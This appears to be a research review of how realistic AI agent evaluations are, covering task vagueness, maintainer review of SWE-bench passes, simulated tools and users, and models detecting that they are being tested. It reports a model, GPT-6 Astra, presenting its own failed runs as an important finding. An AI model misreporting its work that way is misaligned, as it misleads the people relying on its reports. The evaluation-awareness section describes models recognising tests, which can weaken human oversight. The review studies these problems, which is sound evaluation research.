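Two tasks on the same subject can differ in how clearly the user states them. Benchmark instructions usually contain everything the agent needs, and the designers have often cleaned the data and chosen the tools. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves some of this work to the agent in a set of 437 tasks. Agents get a general toolbox and access to the open internet. They have to find a suitable online tool in 57 tasks, combine several tools in 125, and clean data before analysing it in another 57.

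The remaining 198 tasks test searching. All have vague descriptions, and 84 also contain false details. In one, a user tries to identify an anime from a partly mistaken memory of its monsters. Some of these requests come from social media posts by people who misremembered what they were looking for. The researchers made others by taking a Wikipedia entry, replacing names with indirect descriptions, and adding wrong details with phrases that signal doubt. GPT-5 averaged 46% on the whole set. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

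The low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the noise. To measure that, a tester would need to give the same agent a clean and a noisy version of each task. The proportion of misleading requests also depends on how the researchers built the set, and real users may misremember far less often, or more often. Every task still has one short correct answer, and the researchers checked that the added noise hadn't changed it. Many vague requests at work have no such answer. An agent told to "make the report look better" has to ask what the user means or guess.

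Somerstep and colleagues tested whether an agent asks for details missing from a request. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from O\*NET tasks, removed important details from the requests, and had a model play a user who could supply them. This produced about 3,200 usable conversations. The agent, Kimi K2.5, most often asked for only part of what was missing. It completed more of the intended steps with the user's help than when it worked alone from a full request, but it made more mistakes in its tool calls and more claims that the tool results didn't support. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the user supplying missing details from the effect of the user steering the work. Kimi K2.5 also played the user and the tools, so the result may not hold for human users.

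### Who decides whether the work is good enough

Even when a benchmark copies a request exactly, its task can differ from the real one, because the scoring defines what counts as done. SWE-bench accepts a code change if it passes automatic tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads the change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. The rejection figure that Kirgis and colleagues cite comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by five models.

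The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers evidently disagree, or change their minds, about a third of the time, even on work that had already been accepted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for this inconsistency.

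Maintainers rejected some changes over style, but others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The breakdown also shows how a benchmark score can rise without much practical gain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many attempts went from failing the tests to passing them with poor-quality code, while the share that maintainers accepted barely changed. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance generally improves more slowly than test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR compared only models that were the best available at release.

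The set-up differed from normal review. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The developers in SWE-chat often corrected or interrupted their agents, which is the kind of feedback this study left out. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

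Correcting the mix of tasks does not fix a mismatch in scoring. If the 70% coding success rate in the earlier example meant passing automatic tests, and reviewers would reject half of those passes, the true coding success rate would be 35% and the reweighted score would fall from 52% to 38%.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organisation can avoid several of these problems by testing agents on its own tasks and grading them by its own standards. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

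Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An automatic check that the report existed and contained results might well have passed it.

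In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong found that none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Tests like this contain few tasks, so small differences between models mean little. If one model meets every criterion on one of 11 equally weighted tasks and another meets none, that task alone moves their averages about 9 points apart. The models might also rank differently at another organisation with different work and standards.

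A test built from an organisation's own work can become less representative of that work over time. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. To estimate that share, Epoch would have to restore the chart task and weight every task by how often its staff do it.

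## How faithfully simulated tools behave

A task copied exactly from real work is still a poor test if the simulated tools respond in ways the real ones never would. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to mismatches between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked for. Tool fidelity, one part of environment realism, covers both what a tool returns and what it changes.

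### What a simulated tool has to get right

Suppose an agent uses a company's room-booking service to move a team meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday. It looks for a free room, books one for Wednesday at 10:00 and cancels the Tuesday booking. If a language model simulates the service, the simulation can fail in several independent ways, and each needs its own check.

Output format is the easiest aspect to check. The real service returns a record with a booking number, a room and a start time, and a short program can test whether the simulated response has the same fields. A sentence confirming the booking would fail this check even if it were accurate.

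The content also has to be correct given the service's current state, which is everything the service has stored at that moment. If a colleague has already booked Room 4 for Wednesday at 10:00, a request to book it for that time should return an error. A tester has to know the state to check this, because a confirmation for an occupied room can look normal.

Later responses have to reflect earlier changes. Once the agent has cancelled the Tuesday booking, a list it requests twenty calls later shouldn't include that booking. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which deleting report.txt may produce no informative output, but a later attempt to read the file should return a missing-file error. The simulating model has to work out the change when it happens and keep track of it.

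Real services also fail or respond slowly for reasons unrelated to the request. The booking service might time out after storing the booking, and a careless agent would then book the room twice. Testers can't observe this mistake in a simulation where every call succeeds at once. Williams and colleagues consider such failures important because they often lead to misaligned behaviour. A tester can compare the simulation's error rate and response times with those in real logs.

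A tool call can have side effects beyond the change the agent asked for. Booking a meeting, for example, might send an email to everyone invited and add an entry to an audit log. The tool's response may not mention either, so the tester has to compare the stored data before and after the call. A safety test may depend on such details, for example if it checks whether an agent tampers with the log.

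A judge can grade several of these properties at once. Long and colleagues use the scoring method of AgentWorldBench, a benchmark for models that simulate environments. GPT-5.2 scores each simulated response from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69.5 across seven environments when simulating from a prompt alone, and 75.9 when it could also consult a structured record of how each environment had behaved. The average makes simulators easy to compare, but a well-formatted, plausible confirmation of an impossible booking could still score quite well.

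### The replay test

A replay test compares a simulated tool with the real one. The tester takes a recorded call to the real tool, puts the simulation into the state the real service was in just before that call, makes the same call to the simulated tool and compares the two responses. The comparison would be unfair if the starting states differed. For example, if the recorded call booked a room for employee 5132 but the simulation had no such employee, the simulated tool would return an error even if its logic were correct.

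Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *MCP-Persona* on their simulation of Lark, an office platform with chat and calendars. Before building it, they recorded how the live service responded to valid calls written by annotators and to invalid ones generated by a language model, with faults such as missing fields or contradictory values. A language model then used these records to write each simulated tool as a Python program. For comparison, they also simulated the tools from documentation alone.

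The test covered all 14 Lark tools and used 50 real traces, half of them successful calls and half failed ones. The researchers worked backwards from each trace to reconstruct the state before the call.

| Result of the replay test | Simulation from recorded behaviour | Simulation from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the call succeeds | 94% | 58% |
| Valid calls wrongly rejected | 2 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
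| Invalid calls wrongly accepted | 1 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| BLEU | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | 0.87 | 0.32 |

The last four rows show how similar the text of the simulated and real responses is, on a scale from 0 to 1. TF-IDF similarity compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. ROUGE and BLEU count shared words and phrases, and METEOR also counts different forms of the same word as matches.

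The simulation based on documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls, which Wang, Niu and colleagues attribute to restrictions the model invented. It also tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's own error codes. An auditor that imitates a real product from memory may make similar mistakes, since it also has no recordings to work from. The 94% figure is encouraging but imprecise, because it comes from only 50 traces, fewer than four per tool. Its 95% interval runs from about 84% to 98%.

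A wrong response can score higher on text similarity than a correct one. Suppose the real service returns "You have Room 4 on Wednesday at 10:00". A simulated response with "Thursday" in place of "Wednesday" shares seven of the eight words but gives the wrong day. "Booking confirmed: Wednesday, 10:00, Room 4" is correct but shares only four. Similarity scores also don't account for changes the tool made but didn't mention in its response.

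Another approach is to check whether simulated tools change the verdict on a whole task. *Gecko* (2026) had a judge decide whether agents had completed their tasks, in runs with real tools and in runs with simulated ones. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, and 87.5% of failures with both. The simulation therefore preserved most of the evidence the judge needed, but a judge can reach the right verdict even when several tool results in a run are wrong.

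### Correct responses that hide a wrong state

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scores the new state as well as the response. It has 400 single tool calls from 167 artificial environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. Each environment is an ordinary program, so the researchers can get the correct response and new state by executing the call, without a judge.

The model under test receives the tool's source code, the call and the stored data from before the call. It predicts the response and lists every data item that the call should add, modify or delete. A program applies those changes to the old data and checks whether the result exactly matches the correct new state. A separate score records whether the predicted response exactly matches the real one.

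Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases when a call should have left the data unchanged, but in only 10% to 23% when it should have changed something. Accuracy was between 36% and 72% for calls with one change and no higher than 4% for calls with five. On a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes, accuracy was 53% to 81% for one change and 1% to 6% for five. Turning on the models' reasoning barely helped.

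The difficulty of predicting a call's effects depends on how varied the changes are, as well as how many there are. One call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and six models predicted it perfectly because all ten changes followed the same pattern. They did much worse when a call changed several fields for different reasons. For example, verifying a one-time password changed five fields, one of which recorded the time of the call. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because its predicted time was 34 seconds off.

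An error like that would be harmless in most agent tests, so exact matching is sometimes too strict. But values that depend on when the call runs appeared in only 23% to 28% of failures on calls with three or more changes. Models much more often left out records that the call should have created, omitting them in 68% to 79% of the failed predictions that should have included one. One call for returning equipment should have updated four fields and added a log entry, and every model got it wrong. In the room-booking example, leaving out the new record would leave the audit log empty.

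Some models also invented rules, as the documentation-based simulation of Lark had done. Given three valid wildlife sightings to store, three models rejected them as having invalid latitudes. A fourth rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart.

Errors are hardest to detect when the simulated tool's response is correct. For four of the seven models, the response matched the real one exactly in 50% to 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. A replay test that compared only responses would have passed all of these. The agent wouldn't notice them either, at least until a later call depended on the missing or incorrect data.

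These results don't translate directly into an error rate for automated audits. EnvSimBench makes simulation easier by supplying the complete state and the source code, whereas an auditor usually has to infer the state from the conversation. But an auditor that invents a company has no real database to match, so a missing log entry matters only if the agent looks for it or the tester's verdict depends on it. Newer models may also do better than the seven in the study. Still, when a test depends on several linked records, it seems safer to store them in ordinary code, as Wang, Niu and colleagues did, than to rely on a model to keep them consistent.

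### OpenAI's simulation of its own coding agents

A coding agent can depend on far more state than a booking service holds, including a large codebase, network services and the results of hundreds of earlier calls. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could simulate this state well enough to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave when OpenAI's staff used it in Codex. They uniformly sampled about 120,000 sessions between employees and GPT-5.4 from the traffic for which they had the full state of the code. They kept each real conversation up to the final turn and had GPT-5.5 continue from there.

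The researchers couldn't practically restore every outside system to its earlier state. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems would have avoided that problem but risked causing the harms they wanted to forecast. They therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results and gave it four aids.

The simulator could read the original session, so if GPT-5.5 made the same call as GPT-5.4 had, the simulator could return the recorded result. This also let it reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. It had a container with the codebase as it stood at the time, including files that the employee hadn't yet saved to version control, and could run any command there that didn't need the network or other outside systems. It could search a database of calls and responses from other sessions to see what each tool's output normally looks like. It also had read-only access to network services,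 so it could look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a session and two continuations of it in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The realism win rate is how often the discriminator picked the simulated continuation, so 50% means it did no better than chance. The four aids together raised the win rate from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid the researchers tested separately seemed to help, and combining them helped more.

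The simulator and discriminator came from the same model family, which weakens this evidence. If GPT-5.4 has learned a rare error message incorrectly, it may reproduce the mistake as the simulator and miss it as the discriminator. The researchers also used agents to tune the two prompts against each other over eight rounds, alternately raising the simulator's win rate and strengthening the discriminator. This tuning removes the flaws that this discriminator catches, but it can leave others. A more convincing test would use discriminators from other developers on sessions that were not used for tuning.

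The win rate may also depend on which models wrote the continuations. GPT-5.4 wrote the real ones and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated ones, so the discriminator could have reacted to differences between the models as well as between the tools. Using the same model for both would remove the difference between models.

OpenAI made such a same-model comparison for behaviour. It had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions with simulated tools, then compared the rates of several kinds of misaligned behaviour with those in the real sessions. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the rates agreed "just about, within error bars". This is arguably stronger evidence than the win rate, because it concerns the behaviour that the simulation is meant to forecast. But it may overstate how faithful the simulator would be with a new model. GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many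 of its original calls, for which the simulator has recorded results, while a new model will more often do something the original session doesn't cover. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. New kinds of misbehaviour are also most likely to appear in those cases.

### How errors build up over a long run

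An early mistake can do far more damage than a late one, because the simulator and the agent both build on it. Suppose the simulated booking service wrongly confirms Room 4. The agent then announces the new room to the team and cancels the Tuesday booking. Every later response may be consistent with the false confirmation, but the real service would have returned an error, and the agent would have looked for another room. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in simulators generally, where even a model that is accurate one step at a time can fail over a long run because its small errors feed into its later predictions.

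Even a low error rate per call can also make an error likely over a long run. If 2% of simulated tool results were wrong, independently of one another, a run of 46 calls (about the average for a session in AgentLogs) would have a 40% chance of containing no errors.

Long and colleagues measured the effect on whole runs by having an agent complete tasks in a simulated environment, then replaying its actions in the real one. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent succeeded in 93% of tasks in the real game and 97% when a prompted model simulated the game. But when the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated runs in the real game, only 3% of the tasks succeeded. In one typical case, the agent used a "put" command that the game doesn't support. The simulator reported that the object was in place, and the agent carried on as if it were. With the researchers' improved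 simulator, which keeps an explicit record of the state, the agent succeeded in 88% of simulated tasks and 85% on replay, so comparing only the success rates in simulation would have favored the much worse simulator.

Replaying whole runs shows that errors matter, but not how quickly they build up. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* by having a simulator predict a fixed target, such as the result of step 30 in a recorded run. For a one-step test, they gave the simulator the real history up to step 29 and the next action. For a ten-step test, they gave it the real history up to step 20 and the next ten recorded actions. Both tests had the same target, so a lower score over ten steps couldn't be due to a harder target.

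In CEO-Bench, a simulated company, a model that took its own predictions as input scored 92.5 out of 100 over one step and 70.3 over ten. The researchers' own method, which predicts all the changes in a single pass, fell from 93.8 to 81.7. They also planted a false fact, a loss of $5,000 a week, to see how long the error would affect predictions. It lowered the score of a model that reused its predictions by 8 to 14 points at every distance from one step to ten. It lowered the single-pass model's score by 1.7 points on average. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect on either model.

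The same procedure would work for an agent's tools. A tester could take real tool results from recorded sessions, start the simulation 1, 5, 10 and 20 calls before each one, supply the recorded calls and plot accuracy against the number of simulated calls. Because the tester scores only the last result, the line would be roughly flat if errors never carried over. But some decline would be unavoidable, because a simulator that starts earlier has less information about the real environment. For example, it lacks the contents of any file that the agent first opens during the simulated calls. Giving the simulator a copy of the files would help the tester separate the effect of missing information from that of accumulated error. The method also keeps the agent's actions fixed. In a live test, the agent would react to a wrong result and might move even further from what it would have done in deployment.

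Real information can interrupt the build-up of errors in a simulation. In *From Word to World* (2025), specially trained simulators stayed consistent over long runs in structured text games but drifted in more open-ended environments. Starting a simulation with real search results raised consistency with the real environment from 56% to nearly 100% for one agent. OpenAI's Codex simulation also uses real information, since it starts from a real conversation and runs many commands on real code. In a standard Petri audit, the auditor generates every tool result, so a fidelity score based on single calls is weak evidence of how realistic the results are by the thirtieth turn.

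## How closely simulated users resemble people

A test with realistic tools can still mislead if its simulated user doesn't act like a person. The simulated user states the request, answers the agent's questions and decides when to stop. It may also rate the result, as a customer might in a survey. A simulator that volunteers every detail makes the task easier and raises the agent's success rate, even if the scoring is perfect. A simulator can also hold a realistic conversation but inflate the ratings because it is too easily pleased.

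The most direct test is to replace the simulated user with real people. Two research groups did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. Normally, a language model plays the customer by following a written instruction, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, and an automatic check compares the final database with the expected one.

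### People in place of the simulator

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States through a crowd-work site to play the customer. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, so the researchers could also compare the groups with each other. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The people rated their own conversations in a survey, and models rated the same conversations.

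The researchers compared behaviour on four dimensions. Communication style (D1) covers features such as politeness and message length. Information pattern (D2) covers how much the user reveals and how early. Clarification (D3) covers uncertainty, questions and pushback, and error reaction (D4) covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each dimension contains several metrics, mostly counts of words or patterns. For a metric with value M for the simulator and H for people, the Dice score is

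Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

It is 100 when the values are equal and falls as their ratio moves away from 1. These are the scores for GPT-4o on four metrics:

| Share of user turns with | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| A polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |
| An expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

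A dimension's score is the average over its metrics.

The researchers also compared how often the agent succeeded. They sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of tasks in bin) × |success rate with simulator − success rate with people|

Suppose, with three bins for brevity, that 20% of tasks are hard, 50% medium and 30% easy. The agent succeeds at 10%, 60% and 90% of them, respectively, with the simulator, and at 30%, 50% and 80% with people. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12. The overall success rates, 59% with the simulator and 55% with people, differ by only 4 points, because the simulator's success rate is too low on hard tasks and too high on the others, and these errors partly cancel. They don't cancel in the ECE, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap.

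The last ingredient is the mean absolute error (MAE) between the model's ratings and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The User-Sim Index (USI) averages all six parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

Of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1 resembled people most closely, with an index of 76.0, the average of six scores ranging from 45.1 to 88.1. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

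### An easier customer

Most of the errors made the agent's job easier. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant answered in fragments, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote complete, courteous sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The participant told it bluntly and repeatedly that the reservation was wrong, but GPT-4o apologised and agreed to add three bags to the wrong booking.

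The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to trouble following the role instructions, since these four models also scored poorly on the index. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that simulators trained on real conversations substantially lower assistants' apparent performance. This may be because such simulators are more realistic, but they may also have trouble following their role instructions.

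The evidence that simulators complain too little is weaker than the evidence on politeness. The researchers counted emotional and accusing words in all turns, not just those after an agent's mistake. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used emotional language in 1.3% of turns, the same rate as people.

Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. The automatic check can't replace people's ratings either, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can also be wrong, for instance if an agent reports a refund that it never made.

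### Differences between simulators, tasks and people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks and varied the model that simulated the customer. Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate by almost 9 points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate was 67.8% with GPT-4o and 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking. Part of the difference may arise because newer models had seen the benchmark in training.

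For the comparison with people, the researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most of the nine groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran candidates five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%.

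With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about 5 points less than with the simulator, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks it had always failed with the simulator, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

The gap on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers sorted the tasks into levels using the same simulated runs that they compared with people. A task that the agent completes a fifth of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs and being placed in the 0% level. Even if the simulator were perfect, the agent would probably succeed in some runs with people at that level. Using new simulated runs for the comparison would remove this bias. Each level also has only three tasks, so one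 unusual task can shift a result considerably. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, although average success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

The differences between groups of Americans were large. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was about right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The calibration errors were 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries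 were small and not statistically significant.

### What the User-Sim Index can hide

The index gives its six parts equal weight, but the parts that vary more between simulators have more influence on the ranking. Among the 31 simulators, error reaction ranged from 43 to 88 points, while calibration ranged only from 78 to 92, excluding GPT-3.5-turbo. A tester who wants accurate success rates could therefore choose a poor simulator by following the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of 60.3 and an ECE of 0.081, the same ECE as when groups of people were compared with one another. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but a worse ECE, 0.172.

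The figure of 0.081 also shows that an ECE shouldn't be judged against zero, because even two groups of people get different results by chance, and the formula counts every difference as an error. GPT-4o's 0.096 is close to the best anyone could expect from samples of this size.

The Dice score has a similar weakness with rare behaviour. Because it depends only on the ratio between two rates, it can penalise a small difference more heavily than a large one. In the comparison on 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of turns and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0. People were polite in 11% of turns and GPT-5-mini in 44%, which gives a score of 40 even though the difference is 33 percentage points.

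A simulator can also match real users' average behaviour while getting individual users wrong. If half of all customers want a refund and half want an exchange, a simulator could swap every customer's goal without changing the average length or politeness of its messages. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether measures of realism miss such errors by planting ten faults in a simulator, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did not reliably detect any of them. Their own set of measures detected all ten, though they had designed it with such faults in mind.

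The test was demanding because a fault counted as detected only if it lowered the score in at least 97.5% of repeated samples. A changed writing style lowered it in 91%, so it didn't count. The conversations were also about building things like web apps and games, and the researchers didn't test the index's success and rating parts. Still, a simulator can evidently get a good behavioural score while approving broken work, which makes it unfit to rate an agent.

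The human baseline is also imperfect, because crowd workers playing customers can misread their instructions, whereas a real customer knows what they came for. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with participants, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of these mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, would also happen in deployment. Others happen only because the participant is following a script, so the success rates with participants may be too low. Zhou, Sun and colleagues discarded conversations in which GPT-5 rated the participant's role-playing as inadequate, which may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that simulators lack.

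Simulated customers can also resist a sale less than real customers who don't buy. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator wrote the customer's next message from the real history, and another model classified both the real and the simulated message. Customers who never bought resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and weighed up the offer in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. The simulator matched customers who did buy much more closely.

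Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested almost removed the average error, but it remained slightly too keen for non-buyers and became too reluctant for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator still can't identify who should walk away, but even a perfect simulator would show this pattern, because it has no information about how the real conversation ended. If half of the customers with the same history refuse and leave while the other half ask the price and buy, a perfect simulator would refuse half the time in both groups. It would therefore look too keen compared with those who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought. The simulator's error without the instruction is better evidence of a fault, because it was also too keen on average.

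### Using a simulated success rate

A success rate measured with a simulated user is evidence of how well the agent handles that simulator. In customer service tests where a general-purpose model plays the customer, the rate is more likely to be too high than too low compared with the rate for real customers. A test designer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size of the error depends on the simulator, the tasks and the people who will use the agent, and on some tasks the rate may be too low.

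Changing the prompt doesn't reliably make simulated users more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead fits simulated personas to recorded sessions and reproduces real success rates and failures on τ-bench better than other persona methods. A company with suitable records of its own users could try this.

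Simulators are more useful for comparing agents, provided that every agent faces the same one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators against real users' reactions to nine agents, with about 1,000 sessions per agent. The most accurate simulated ranking had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real one, which corresponds to putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator with the highest overall score on their measures ordered 26 pairs correctly. A large lead in simulation therefore probably reflects a real difference between agents, but a narrow one may not appear with real users.

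Test designers need some conversations with real people to support claims about people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain. With 200 independent human conversations and a success rate near 65%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal an error as large as the 14-point gap in their study, but it can't reliably show which of two similar agents is better.

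## Whether a model can tell a test from real use

A tester can check tasks, tools and simulated users separately, but an agent encounters them together, and a flaw in any of them may reveal that it is being tested. To check for this, a tester can use single-transcript classification, which means showing a model many finished transcripts from both tests and real use, one at a time, and asking which kind each one is.

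### Calculating an AUROC

The judge usually answers several differently worded questions about each transcript. Its score for the transcript is the share of answers that say "test". Suppose a judge answers five questions about each of seven transcripts:

| Source of transcripts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Test | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Deployment | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 |

The AUROC is the share of test–deployment pairs in which the test transcript has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Three test transcripts and four deployment transcripts make 12 pairs. The two test transcripts with a score of 0.8 score higher than all four deployment transcripts, which contributes 8. The third test transcript scores higher than two, ties with one and scores lower than one, which adds 2.5. The AUROC is therefore 10.5/12 = 0.875.

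The judge reads one transcript at a time, so transcripts are paired only in the calculation. Showing the judge two together can change its verdict. In *measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile*, models that recognised a test when shown its transcript alone became less certain when shown a second transcript with it.

Asking about tests may make a judge suspicious. If the question added 0.2 to every score in the example, the judge would rate two of the four deployment transcripts above 0.5 instead of one, but the AUROC would stay at 0.875 because the transcripts would still be ranked in the same order. The AUROC could change if the question raised suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

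An AUROC also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV). At any threshold, the share of test transcripts above it exceeds the share of deployment transcripts above it by at most TV. This limits the AUROC to 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, so

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

Leaving sampling error aside, an AUROC of 0.875 means that TV is at least 0.5.

### EvalDetectBench

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to measure systematically whether models can tell a test from real use. It tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the transcripts and changed the method for choosing the questions.

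The collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests such as SWE-bench, GDPval and Petri audits, and 333 from deployment, including coding sessions that users had published and chats they had shared online. Twelve models served as judges. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. This implies a TV of at least 0.31 based on the weakest judges' results and at least 0.53 based on the strongest's. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4. All twelve models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

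These figures are weak evidence about agent tests in particular, because two-thirds of the transcripts are chats. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the deployment ones, so a judge that ignored the content and called every chat a test would get an AUROC of 0.60. Some labels are also debatable. Twenty deployment transcripts use Anthropic's red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. A judge could reasonably call these transcripts tests, but doing so would lower its AUROC.

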